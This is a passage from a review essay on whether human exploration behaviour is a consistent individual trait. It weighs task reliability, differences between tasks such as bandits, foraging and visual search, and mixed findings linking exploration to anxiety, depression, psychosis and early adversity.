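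In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether measurement error explains the disagreement between tasks. They gave 548 people five tasks, including a four-armed bandit and a version of Gershman's two-armed bandit, and 115 people repeated them two weeks later. The fitted parameters had good to excellent reliability. Yet parameters that should measure similar things in different tasks were generally unrelated, which would be surprising if error were the main obstacle. The exceptions all involved parameters that resemble the weight on value. This is consistent with Witte and colleagues' finding that people who choose steadily in one bandit task tend to do so in others.

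### What better fitting and longer testing gain

Hierarchical fitting can raise reliability without making everyone's estimates more precise. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, simulated a group in which the data gave precise estimates for half the people and noisy ones for the rest. The retest correlation was 0.413 with separate fits and 0.657 with hierarchical fitting. The method pulls the noisy estimates towards the group average, where they have less influence on the correlation. If everyone's estimates are equally noisy, they all move towards the average in the same proportion and the correlation doesn't change. Witte and colleagues used hierarchical fitting, so their low reliabilities already include any gain from it.

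Some researchers fit both sessions in a single model that also estimates the correlation between them. Katahira and colleagues argue that this correlation may mainly reflect how stable the true parameters are, with much of the estimation error already removed. If so, it should not be used as the reliability in Spearman's formula, because people's individual scores still contain that error. Pike and colleagues used this approach alongside separate fits. To the extent that their high reliabilities depend on it, measurement error could still be lowering the correlations between their tasks.

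Longer testing reduces error more directly. If a task has a reliability of ρ, a version k times as long should have a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

provided that the extra trials measure the same thing. Witte and colleagues used 80 games of the horizon task, half as many as in the original. Doubling the number would raise the reliability of directed exploration from 0.30 to about 0.46, and that of value-guided exploration from 0.105 to 0.19.

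However, more trials can't remove day-to-day changes. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people on a set of tasks over several days and concluded that researchers may need more than one session to measure a stable trait. The first session can also be unrepresentative. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, then levelled off.

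Exploration is also harder to measure because people have less to learn as a round goes on. In Witte and colleagues' two-armed bandit, people on average preferred uncertain machines at first but avoided them after five choices, and the team suggests stopping rounds there. Adding rounds is therefore a better way to collect more data than making each round longer. Better task design can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes new versions of the flanker task and similar tests that reliably distinguish individuals in under 100 trials.

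Better measurement would raise the observed correlation between two tasks only up to their true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.3 and both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.15. Making both tasks four times as long raises their reliability to 0.8, but the observed correlation rises only to 0.24.

Unreliable tasks also require larger samples. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study needs 84 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 if both measures are perfectly reliable, but 239 if both have a reliability of 0.6. Meyers and Koehler had only 52 to 71 people for each pair of tasks in their second study.

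### Risk preference and other behavioural tasks

Tasks that measure willingness to take risks, such as choosing between lotteries, also agree poorly with each other. In a 2017 study by Frey and colleagues, cited by Anvari and colleagues, behavioural measures of risk preference had an average retest correlation of 0.46 after six months, but no common factor explained behaviour across the tasks. Anvari and colleagues also describe a study by Pedroni and colleagues that fitted the same model of risky choice to three tasks and still found correlations below 0.12 between its parameters across tasks.

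*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from about 579,000 people. The last column of the table shows the review's averages after a rough Spearman correction.

| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation between measures of this type | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
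| Questions about willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Questions about how often people do risky things | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that low reliability is the main reason the measures agree poorly, because reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures correlated. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life accounted for about 11% of that variation.

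The corrected figure for behavioural tasks seems to contradict them, because tasks with a reliability of 0.25 could correlate at 0.25 at most, on average, and these come close to that limit. Both results can be right if most of the tasks are similarly unreliable, since low reliability then weakens all their correlations without explaining why some pairs agree better than others. The figure of 0.80 may also be too high as a guide to risk-taking in general, because the averages come from different sets of measures and the tasks mostly concern money. The questions about risky habits cover a wider range, from smoking to driving, and they agree no better than the tasks despite being more than twice as reliable.

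Measurement error explains less of the weak correlation between exploration tasks than it does for risk tasks. The behavioural scores in Anvari and colleagues' study were more than twice as reliable as those from the risk tasks, so measurement error limited their correlations far less, but most of the correlations were still close to zero.

Behavioural tasks do agree in some other areas, so weak agreement is not inevitable. Anvari and colleagues cite research that found general tendencies across tasks for impulsivity, self-regulation and pro-social behaviour. Working-memory tests agree too, and two of the three that Witte and colleagues used had reliabilities above 0.75. Memory tests may have an advantage because everyone is trying to remember as much as possible, whereas people who are equally keen to earn points in an exploration task can follow quite different plans.

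## How much of the weak correlation comes from differences between the tasks

Even perfectly reliable scores can correlate weakly if the tasks reward different behaviour. Every exploration task involves some choice between gathering information and collecting reward, but the tasks differ in what players must give up to get information, how long it stays useful, whether players can return to an option they passed over, and how much exploring increases the total reward.

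### One rule can produce very different scores

In the sampling paradigm, people lose no points by gathering information. In Anvari and colleagues' version, someone who cared only about points would have taken all 100 permitted draws before making the choice that counted. People took 18 on average, so their scores probably depend partly on how much they minded spending the time. In observe-or-bet, by contrast, people give up a bet on every trial they spend watching.

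Information also goes out of date in some tasks but not others. Suppose a player rechecks a slot machine whenever the standard deviation of their estimate of its average payoff exceeds 8 points. If single payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and the averages are stable, one play of each machine is enough and the player never rechecks. In the restless bandit, the averages drift, and at the usual rate the uncertainty about an unplayed machine passes 8 points after about eight trials. Over 200 trials, the same rule produces about 75 checks of the three machines the player is not currently favouring.

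Whether players can return to an earlier option also matters. In the secretary problem, they can't go back to a candidate they have rejected, and they succeed only if they hire the best one. With 40 candidates, the best plan is to reject the first 15 and then take the next one who beats them all. This plan involves seeing about 30 candidates on average. If players could go back, they would not have to turn down good candidates to learn what a good one looks like.

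Finally, exploring helps more in some tasks than in others. In Witte and colleagues' simulations, seeking out uncertain machines worked well in the restless bandit but not in the horizon task. Even with the noisier payoffs from an earlier version of the horizon task, trying the less familiar machine improved players' judgement of which was better in only 9.3% of the relevant games. In the two-armed bandit, exploring helped slightly with Witte and colleagues' own payoffs but not with another study's, so its benefit can differ even between versions of the same task.

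These examples explain why one person might explore a lot in one task and little in another, but a correlation falls only if people's ranking changes. Differences in how well people adapt can change it. In Anvari and colleagues' optional stopping task, each box contains between 0 and 10 points, all values being equally likely, and players keep the best value they have found, minus the fees. If the best so far is b, the next box beats it with probability (10 − b)/10, by an average of (10 − b)/2. The expected gain from opening it is therefore

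(10 − b)² / 20

A player who maximises points stops when this gain no longer exceeds the fee. At the lowest fee, 0.05 points, this player stops at a value of 9 or more, after about nine boxes on average. At the highest fee, 0.4 points, the player stops at about 7.2 or more, after three or four boxes. Someone who always opens six boxes would explore less than this player at the lowest fee and more at the highest. In a group made up of these two types, scores at the two fees would therefore be negatively correlated, even if everyone was equally curious.

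### The same rewards by location and by pattern

Wu and colleagues made the best-matched comparison, giving 129 people two tasks with the same kind of reward structure. In the spatial task, people moved a highlighted square around an 8-by-8 grid. In the pattern task, they saw a single striped patch and used the same arrow keys to change its tilt and number of stripes, each of which had eight settings. Both tasks had 64 options and ten rounds of 20 choices. The sessions were about 18 hours apart, and half the people did the spatial task first. Before each task, they practised matching target squares or patches until they got nine out of ten right.

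Neighbouring squares paid similar amounts, as did similar patches, so people could guess the value of options they had never tried. The model that best described their choices estimates each untried option from the ones already tried, giving more weight to those that are more similar. It measures the similarity of two options as

similarity = exp(−d² / 2λ²)

where d is the distance between them and λ sets how far a person generalises. With a λ of 2, options one step apart have a similarity of 0.88 and options four steps apart have one of 0.14. The model then adds an uncertainty bonus and decision noise, as the bandit models do.

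People generalised about equally far in both tasks, but in the pattern task their uncertainty bonus was much lower and their choices were more random. When Wu and colleagues asked them to rate untried options, their estimates were equally accurate and their confidence was about the same in both tasks, so the difference did not arise because people had lost track of what they didn't know. In the pattern task, they apparently did not, or could not, use this knowledge to decide where to look. The grid shows every location at once, whereas the pattern task shows one patch at a time, so people may have had trouble working out which patches they had neglected.

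Such average shifts don't affect correlations, which Wu and colleagues report separately. People's average rewards in the two tasks had an ordinary correlation of 0.53. For the model parameters, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order across the tasks minus the share whose order reverses. It was 0.43 for random exploration, so about 72% of pairs kept their order, and 0.18 for directed exploration, so 59% did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

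Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller than the ordinary correlation (r) for the same data. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 0.43 for random exploration corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the 0.18 for directed exploration to about 0.28. Random exploration was therefore fairly consistent, though careless or confused players would also look random in both tasks. The result for directed exploration counts more against a general tendency, because the correlation was weak even though the tasks differed only in how the options looked. But Wu and colleagues did not retest people on the same task, so measurement error could explain part of the weakness. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, which is close to what Witte and colleagues found for directed exploration in two of their bandits, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be about 0.56.

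People's confidence ratings correlated at 0.79 across the two tasks, but how they explored did not show the same consistency. The ratings may have been consistent because people differ in how sure they feel, or only because they differ in how they use a rating scale.

### Changing and stable bandits

People seem to use different strategies depending on whether rewards drift. *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment* (Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues, 2023) analysed 30 people who played a restless bandit with four options and then a stable bandit with two options, which won 60% and 10% of the time. In the restless bandit, 20 people were best described by "win-stay, lose-shift", a simple rule under which a player usually repeats a choice after a high reward and switches after a low one. In the stable bandit, the softmax rule best described 20 people. Yet the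 share of trials on which people explored had a correlation of 0.44 across the two tasks.

This correlation is hard to interpret, partly because with 30 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.69. Ferguson and colleagues also defined exploration by whichever model best fitted each person in each task. Under the softmax rule, exploring means choosing an option that doesn't look best. Under win-stay, lose-shift, it means breaking the rule, so staying with an option after a disappointing payoff counts as exploring. When the team fitted each model to both tasks at once, the correlation was similar, at 0.48, but win-stay, lose-shift no longer fitted anyone best. The evidence that people changed strategy therefore depends on how the researchers fitted the models.

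The correlation may also partly reflect how well people played. Those who explored more in the stable bandit chose the better option much less often (r = −0.87), as expected when one option wins six times as often as the other. The experiment was also limited because everyone did the restless bandit first, and the instructions for the stable one gave the two winning rates, so people had little to learn. The analysis was post hoc and used the control group from a study of stress.

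### Reliable strategies that do not carry over

Research on visual search shows that scores can be reliable and still be almost unrelated across similar tasks. Clarke, Irons and colleagues (2022), in *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks*, gave 64 people three tasks, each of which had an efficient strategy that many people did not use:

- In the first, people looked for a tilted line on a screen where the other lines were nearly parallel on one side and jumbled on the other. The efficient strategy is to look at the jumbled side, because a target on the tidy side is visible out of the corner of the eye.
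- In the second, people could report either a red or a blue target, and the efficient choice was the colour with fewer distracting squares.
- In the third, people collected two kinds of target with a mouse, and the score was how many of one kind they collected before switching.

When people repeated the first task about a week later, their strategies correlated with their earlier ones at between 0.63 and 0.86. Earlier studies suggest reliabilities above 0.8 for the other two tasks. But strategies were only weakly correlated across the tasks, and even response times had an average correlation of 0.2. Measurement error can't explain much of the weak correlation between strategies, although a sample of 64 could easily miss a true correlation of about 0.2.

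These scores measure how efficiently people search, not how much reward they give up for information, so they are only indirect evidence about exploration. They show that a shared label such as "visual search" can cover tasks with little in common. Clarke and colleagues point out that success in the first task depended on looking where there was something to learn, in the second on adjusting to changes, and in the third on limiting mental effort. Clarke and Hughes (2026), in *FoMo*, suggest that such differences may reflect strategies people choose rather than an innate skill. If so, someone could be perfectly consistent within one task because they settled on a strategy, then settle on an unrelated strategy for the next.

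### Whether a parameter means the same thing in each task

*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the parameters of a fitted model describe the person and not the peculiarities of the task, as researchers often assume. In the study, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the box task, they looked for coins in one of two boxes, and the coins switched boxes without warning. In the button task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always accurate.

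The parameters varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The learning rate after rewards measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far one reward shifts a person's expectations. It averaged 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the button task. Decision noise was more than three times as high in the box task as in the butterfly task, probably because people had to keep checking whether the coins had moved.

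People's ranking on decision noise carried over only partly from one task to another. After adjusting for age, one standard deviation more decision noise in the butterfly task predicted 0.28 standard deviations more in the box task and 0.19 more in the button task. Between the box and button tasks, which were the least alike, the figure was only 0.04. Without the adjustment, age alone could create a correlation, because children make noisier choices.

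To see how much of the disagreement was error, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players with identical parameters in all three tasks and analysed them in the same way as the real players. The simulated players' parameters carried over between tasks. For decision noise, the correlations were significantly lower in real people than in simulated players for every pair of tasks except the butterfly and button tasks. The method could therefore have detected consistent people, although real people's attention may also drift during a session, which the simulation did not include.

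A parameter can have opposite effects in different tasks. The learning rate after failures describes how strongly people react when a choice goes unrewarded. In the button task, an unrewarded press is always wrong, so reacting strongly helps. In the box task, the correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so reacting less works better. People who performed well had high rates in the button task and low rates in the box task. If the rate were read as a fixed trait, the same good learners would seem sensitive to failure in one task and indifferent to it in the other.

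Decision noise was more consistently related to performance, with noisier choices accompanying poorer performance in all three tasks. It was also associated with missed trials and slow responses, so its consistency across tasks may reflect people's engagement rather than their willingness to explore.

### Correlations in order of similarity

The table arranges published correlations by how alike the tasks are.

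| Similarity | Comparison | Source | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task repeated | Counts in five tasks, a month apart | Anvari and colleagues | 0.44 to 0.69 | 254 |
| Same task repeated | Switch rates in three bandits, six weeks apart | Witte and colleagues | 0.56 to 0.69 | 175 |
| Same task repeated | Directed exploration in three bandits, six weeks apart | Witte and colleagues | 0.30 to 0.51 | 175 |
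| Variants of one task | Short and long versions of three tasks | von Helversen and colleagues | 0.62 to 0.95 | 261 |
| Variants of one task | Chain and grid tasks | Dale and colleagues | 0.48 and 0.64 | Two small samples |
| Variants of one task | Random exploration by location and by pattern | Wu and colleagues | 0.43 (rank) | 129 |
| Variants of one task | Directed exploration by location and by pattern | Wu and colleagues | 0.18 (rank) | 129 |
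| Different bandits | Switch rates | Witte and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.49 | 236 |
| Different bandits | Directed exploration | Witte and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.39 | 236 |
| Different bandits | Exploration rate, drifting and stable | Ferguson and colleagues | 0.44 | 30 |
| Different bandits | Choice noise, the most closely related pair | Pike and colleagues | 0.23 | 548 |
| Different kinds of task | Bandit and alien game | Anvari and colleagues | 0.17 and 0.23 | 678 |
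| Different kinds of task | The other 17 pairs of behavioural scores | Anvari and colleagues | About 0.1 or less, in either direction | 678 |
| Different kinds of task | Secretary problem and sampling paradigm | Meyers and Koehler | 0.24 | 162 |

Correlations generally fall as the tasks become less alike, but many of the rows are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues' figures are rank correlations and would be higher on the usual scale. Participants completed von Helversen and colleagues' short and long versions in quick succession, so a passing mood or a half-understood instruction would raise those correlations, but not the ones from retests weeks later. Counts are mostly more reliable than fitted parameters, so it is unsafe to compare a switch rate from one study with an uncertainty bonus from another. Pike and colleagues' figure has its sign reversed because the two tasks scored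 noise in opposite directions. It rises to about 0.35 when a joint model accounts for estimation error. Ferguson and colleagues' exploration rate doesn't match any other measure in the table.

Comparing the same score within one study is safer. After correction for measurement error, the switch rates in Witte and colleagues' bandits correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, and Anvari and colleagues' bandit and alien-game scores correlated at about 0.30 and 0.41. Perfect agreement would be 1, so differences between the tasks removed roughly a third of the correlation in the first study and 60% to 70% in the second. Most of the second study's other pairs showed almost no correlation. The corrected values are probably too high, so differences between the tasks may matter even more.

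### Whether a tendency limited to similar tasks is general

This drop may mean that people have a general tendency that the demands of each task obscure, or that they have no such tendency. Von Helversen and colleagues raised the first possibility to explain why people did not explore consistently across their fishing, hiring and bandit tasks. Anvari and colleagues reply that a general tendency should appear even across tasks with different structures, so consistency between near-identical tasks, such as Dale and colleagues' chain and grid, is not enough to establish one. Anvari and colleagues chose similar tasks for their own study, yet exploration was inconsistent across most of them.

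One of their main examples is weaker than it looks. They describe the sampling paradigm and observe-or-bet as very similar, but only observe-or-bet makes people give up a chance to earn in order to get information. Patient people could therefore take many samples in the sampling paradigm without being more willing to give up points for information.

However, anyone can find some difference between two tasks after they fail to correlate, so this defence could explain away almost any evidence against a general tendency. Some differences also matter little. The working-memory tests in Witte and colleagues' study combined remembering with different mental work, such as arithmetic or judging symmetry, and still correlated with each other about as well as switch rates did across three bandits. A tendency that disappears whenever the task changes slightly would do little to predict what someone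 will do in a new situation.

Researchers could test the explanation by changing one feature at a time and predicting the result in advance. The same people might play a bandit in which information is free and another in which they must give up points to get it, then repeat both to measure reliability. If giving up points is what separates the tasks, the correlation should fall when that feature changes and hold up when only the pictures change. Wu and colleagues' experiment already suggests that, for directed exploration, the correlation does not hold up when only the pictures change.

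Anvari and colleagues suggest that if exploration turns out to be domain-specific, researchers will have to find out where each domain ends. Someone who orders unfamiliar dishes in restaurants may or may not also try new recipes at home, and no one can tell from a bandit task whether the two behaviors belong to the same domain.

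## Whether questionnaires and psychiatric symptoms track exploration in tasks

Exploration scores would be useful to clinical researchers if they reflected behaviour outside the task. Someone who is afraid of lifts and always takes the stairs never finds out that lifts are safe, so a reluctance to explore could prolong the fear. Computational psychiatry, which uses mathematical models of behaviour to study mental illness, tries to measure such processes. If anxious people had an unusually low information bonus, for instance, clinicians could try to raise it and check whether the treatment had worked.

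It is often unclear whether an illness should increase or decrease exploration. Anxious people might avoid unfamiliar options because they dislike uncertainty, or try those options to get rid of the uncertainty. Depressed people might lack the motivation to try new things, or might care so little about rewards that they have no reason to stay with the best option. People with psychosis may see the world as changeable, which would give them a reason to keep checking other options.

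### Mixed results across diagnoses

*Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies with a total of 4,945 participants. Some studies covered more than one condition.

| Condition | Studies | More exploration | Less exploration | No difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
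| Depression | 17 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Anxiety | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The apparently consistent finding of more exploration in psychosis comes mostly from studies using reversal learning tasks, in which the better option changes without warning. These studies usually measure how often people choose the worse option, or estimate how loosely their choices follow value. In a study by Reddy and colleagues, for example, patients with schizophrenia made errors on 45% of trials, compared with 40% for healthy people, and the review counts this as more exploration. Patients who had trouble remembering which option was better would produce the same result.

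Lloyd and colleagues had predicted that depressed people would explore less, but in six of the ten studies that compared patients with healthy people, the patients explored more. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that depressed people may be less sensitive to reward. In the softmax formula, lower sensitivity to reward looks the same as more exploration, because the weight w multiplies estimated value. If two machines are 6 points apart, a player with a weight of 0.2 chooses the better one 77% of the time. A player who cares half as much about points but otherwise plays the same way chooses it 65% of the time, as if their weight were 0.1.

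### Anxiety in different tasks

Fan and colleagues ran the largest of the anxiety studies, testing 985 people on a two-armed bandit with stable and drifting machines. They used questionnaires to separate somatic anxiety, meaning physical symptoms such as sweating and trembling, from worry, low mood and low self-esteem. In their first experiment, with 501 people, the average weight on relative uncertainty was 0.137, and it was 0.070 lower for each additional unit of somatic anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.134). People with more somatic anxiety also followed the difference in value between the machines more closely, so they did less of both kinds of exploration, seeking out the more uncertain machine and choosing at random.

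In the second experiment, people predicted each machine's payoff and rated their confidence. Those with more somatic anxiety underestimated the difference in uncertainty between the machines. They may have explored less because they thought there was less to learn, not because they valued information less.

*Lower levels of directed exploration and reflective thinking* also linked anxiety and depression to less directed exploration, among 416 people from the community who did the horizon task. But in *A neural and behavioral trade-off between value and uncertainty underlies exploratory decisions*, Aberg, Toren and Paz found that more anxious people explored more in a three-armed bandit and earned less as a result. According to Lloyd and colleagues, the main result came from 28 people. It is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70 (confidence interval roughly 0.44 to 0.85), far higher than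 most links between questionnaires and behaviour.

Lloyd and colleagues suggest that anxious people explore more in ordinary bandit tasks and less in horizon, foraging and volatile bandit tasks. This division is less clear than it seems, because they at one point describe Fan and colleagues' bandit task as a horizon task, and Aberg and colleagues also used a bandit that changed over time. With only six studies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

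*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* proposes that anxiety's effect on information seeking depends on what the information costs. In its experiment, people with more somatic anxiety wanted information less when it was free, but anxious people sought more of it when they had to pay, even though they could not use it. The paper argues that anxious people explored less in Fan and colleagues' study because the study did not charge for information. But trying a worse-looking slot machine means giving up expected points, so information in a bandit task is not really free. The paper also cites Bennett and colleagues, who found that anxious people were more willing to pay for information but also more averse to highly variable outcomes. That aversion could outweigh the willingness to pay in some tasks and not in others.

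In *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, Li, Lavalley and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the study of 416 people, with which their paper shares several authors. Both studies used the horizon task, so differences between tasks can't explain the disagreement. Li, Lavalley and colleagues tested 61 patients with anxiety or depression and 58 healthy people. Everyone did the task twice while wearing a mask, which made it harder to breathe in during one of the runs. The restricted breathing made the patients moderately anxious.

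The patients' directed exploration averaged 5.69 points with normal breathing and 4.89 with restricted breathing. The healthy group's scores were lower and did not change reliably. The evidence is fairly weak, because the groups' responses to restricted breathing differed only just significantly (p = 0.048), and the groups did not differ significantly overall. The abstract reports an effect of 0.39 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.039 for the patients' greater exploration at rest, but the results section gives that p-value for the patients' drop between conditions. Patients with more severe symptoms did not explore reliably more or less than other patients.

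The two horizon studies might both be right, because people with a diagnosis may differ from people who are merely more anxious than average, and long-lasting anxiety may have a different effect from anxiety during the task. But chance could also plausibly explain why their results differ. *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* found strong links between intolerance of uncertainty and foraging in a first sample, and none of them replicated in a second.

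Findings on impulsivity are no more consistent. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found a link between directed exploration in the horizon task and how steeply people discount delayed rewards. Meyers and Koehler found that patience was related to exploration in the sampling paradigm, but not reliably in the observe-or-bet task.

### Schizophrenia in the horizon task

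*Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* (Waltz, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) was the only study in the review that found less exploration in psychosis. In it, 108 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 33 healthy people played 120 games of the horizon task. The patients showed less directed exploration than the healthy group (p = 0.003), but the groups did not differ reliably in random exploration (p = 0.40).

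The average combines two groups of patients. In 79%, directed exploration was only slightly reduced. The other 21%, or about 23 people, almost never chose the less familiar machine, even when it was clearly better. The directed exploration score is the difference between horizons, so someone who avoids that machine at both horizons scores near zero. This group's low scores may therefore reflect a strong aversion to the unknown rather than a failure to see that information is more useful when more choices remain.

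Patients with lower scores on tests of intellectual function tended to show less directed exploration. The healthy group did better than the patients on every cognitive test, so some of the difference in exploration may come from general ability. Nearly all the patients were also taking antipsychotic drugs, which can reduce exploration.

### Why the results should disagree if exploration is task-specific

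If each task partly measures something the others don't, an illness can be related to exploration in one task and not in another. In Witte and colleagues' study, directed exploration in the horizon task correlated with directed exploration in the other two bandit tasks at no more than 0.17. Suppose anxiety correlates at −0.2 with directed exploration in the horizon task, and is related to the score in another bandit task only through what the two scores share. The expected correlation between anxiety and the second score is then −0.2 × 0.17, or about −0.03. A study would need nearly 7,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

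Anxiety may also affect something that matters only in the second task, such as how people react to sudden changes in payoffs, and this could make the correlation there positive. Both results would then be correct for their own tasks, but it would be wrong to describe either as a fact about exploration.

### Refugee children and their Jordanian peers

Lisi, Michalek and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Early Adversity and War Trauma on Learning Under Uncertainty*, show how a second task can change the interpretation of a first. They studied Syrian refugee and Jordanian children living in Amman, mostly between 7 and 12 years old. They expected the refugees to explore less than Jordanian children of the same age, because growing up in unstable conditions might teach children to take rewards while they can.

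In the first experiment, 92 children chose between two doors. In some trials, a friendly monster behind one door gave them a coin, and in others an unfriendly one took a coin away. Each monster was behind one door 80% of the time. The refugee children finished with 7.3 coins on average and the Jordanian children with 5.5.

In a learning model, the two groups had similar learning rates, but the refugee children had a higher inverse temperature, which is the weight on value in the softmax rule. They chose the door that seemed better more consistently, although the difference was reliable only in trials where they could win coins. Many studies would have reported this as reduced exploration.

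Lisi and colleagues tested another 132 children on a foraging task. On each of 30 turns, the children could pick apples from their current tree or move to a new one, and each harvest from the same tree was about 12% smaller than the last. On average, the refugee children left a tree when its yield fell to 6.65 apples, and the Jordanian children left at 6.54. The best time to leave was when the yield fell to 7. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 7.10 in favour of no difference between the groups. This is moderate evidence that they had the same threshold for leaving.

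A third experiment, with 87 of the same children, added a safe door that always gave one coin. The other two doors gave either two coins or nothing, with a 65% chance of two coins behind one and a 35% chance behind the other. The refugee children chose the safe door less often than the Jordanian children did, which suggests that they had not been avoiding risk in the first experiment. After winning two coins, they were more likely to take another risk, whereas the Jordanian children tended to go back to the safe door whether they had won or lost.

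Lisi and colleagues conclude that the refugee children were more sensitive to rewards rather than less inclined to explore. A reanalysis of the first experiment fits this explanation, and so do the leaving thresholds. If a child values every apple twice as much, the current tree and the alternatives both double in value, so the child should still leave at the same point.

However, greater sensitivity to reward should also make children stick to their threshold more consistently, but the model of foraging choices had nearly identical parameters in both groups. The team also proposed this explanation only after seeing the first two results. They planned a fourth experiment to test it directly, but the pandemic kept them from recruiting enough children and the result was inconclusive. Reward sensitivity may depend on the task as much as exploration does.

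### Preferences for information

Studies of information seeking raise the same problem. In *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023) gave 279 people, mostly young students, a "secrets task". In each of 100 trials, people faced a gamble and chose whether to learn the result immediately or after 20 seconds. Knowing early could not change the result, and everyone waited the same time for their points.

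Within the task, people who wanted to learn the outcome early when they could win points also tended to want this when they could lose points (r = 0.73). The questionnaires on curiosity, personality and uncertainty correlated with each other but were barely related to choices in the task. Adding them to a statistical model of those choices did not improve it enough to justify the extra complexity. Liew and colleagues conclude that information preference is not a single thing.

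The task tests this only narrowly, because the information was free and people could not act on it. One of the questionnaires asks mainly about information that people could act on, such as how a different retirement fund would have performed. Someone might want that information without caring whether they learn the result of a small gamble 20 seconds early.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, found more in common across topics. They asked people how much they wanted to know 40 pieces of information about how others saw them, finance or health. On all three topics, people were more interested in information they expected to be useful, information they expected to make them feel better than not knowing, and information about things they often thought about.

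These three motives could recur across domains without individuals being consistent, because each person might weigh them differently in each domain. Kelly and Sharot could test this in only 38 people, who answered questions about finance and, several months later, about health. Across the two domains, the consistency coefficient was 0.62 for the weight on usefulness, 0.45 for the weight on feelings, and 0.27 for the weight on frequency of thought, which was not reliably above zero. When a larger group of 82 people answered finance questions twice, three weeks apart, the coefficient for usefulness was only 0.32. People should be at least as consistent within a domain as between two domains, so these estimates are probably too imprecise to rely on.

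In two samples, the team also found that people whose desire for information depended more on how often they thought about the topic reported fewer psychiatric symptoms (r = −0.24 in both). This correlation concerns why people want information, not how much they seek, and the study measured it only for information about themselves.

### Why questionnaires agree with each other

Scores on questionnaires about curiosity and exploration usually correlate more strongly with each other than with behavior in tasks. Anvari and colleagues found no reliable link between their questionnaires and any task, and Witte and colleagues found none between questionnaires and their two exploration factors. However, Jach and colleagues found that some personality traits predicted how people explored.

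One explanation is that questionnaires measure a real general trait. They ask about many situations, so the peculiarities of each partly cancel out, whereas a bandit task is a single, rather unusual situation. The answers are also stable over time.

Alternatively, people may answer from a general picture of themselves. Someone who thinks of themselves as adventurous may agree with every statement about trying new things, whether or not they often try them. Some scales also contain nearly the same question. In Liew and colleagues' study, a curiosity scale included "The smallest doubt can stop me from seeking out new experiences", and a scale for intolerance of uncertainty included "When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me". Scores on the two scales were strongly related, as one would expect from the wording alone.

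*Schizotypy and subclinical depression relate to specific trait curiosity dimensions* (Sönnichsen, Sobczak and colleagues, 2026) compared general self-descriptions with ratings of curiosity in the moment. One sample of 238 people answered questions about schizotypy (mild experiences that resemble symptoms of psychosis), and another of 264 answered questions about depression. Both groups filled in a curiosity questionnaire and rated how much they wanted to know the answers to trivia questions.

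People who described themselves as less able to cope with uncertainty reported more symptoms. The correlation was −0.50 for problems with attention and speech and −0.26 for depression. But curiosity about the trivia answers was not reliably related to symptoms in either sample, even though the ratings were highly consistent across questions. These ratings are also self-reports, so a rating scale alone does not produce a correlation with symptoms. Overlap in what the questionnaires ask, or in how people see themselves, better explains why coping with uncertainty correlated with symptoms.

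The trivia ratings did correlate with self-reported enjoyment of discovery in the second sample (r = 0.47), though not reliably in the first. The questionnaire may therefore capture some real curiosity, but not the part related to symptoms. To separate a trait from a self-image, researchers need evidence other than self-report, such as ratings by friends or records of what people try. Lloyd and colleagues knew of no study that had compared exploration in tasks with people's readiness to try new things in daily life.

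### What a clinical claim would need

To show that people with an illness explore less in general, researchers would have to give the same patients several kinds of task and find less exploration in each, or a lower score on a factor the tasks share. Lisi and colleagues' first experiment alone would have suggested a plausible but probably mistaken account of how war affects children's exploration.

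They would also have to measure working memory, which correlated at 0.37 with the value-guided factor in Witte and colleagues' study. If patients scored one standard deviation below healthy people on working memory, and the same relationship held within each group, this alone would make their choices about 0.37 standard deviations less steady. Many of the differences that clinical studies report are about that large. But if an illness reduces exploration by impairing memory, adjusting for memory removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

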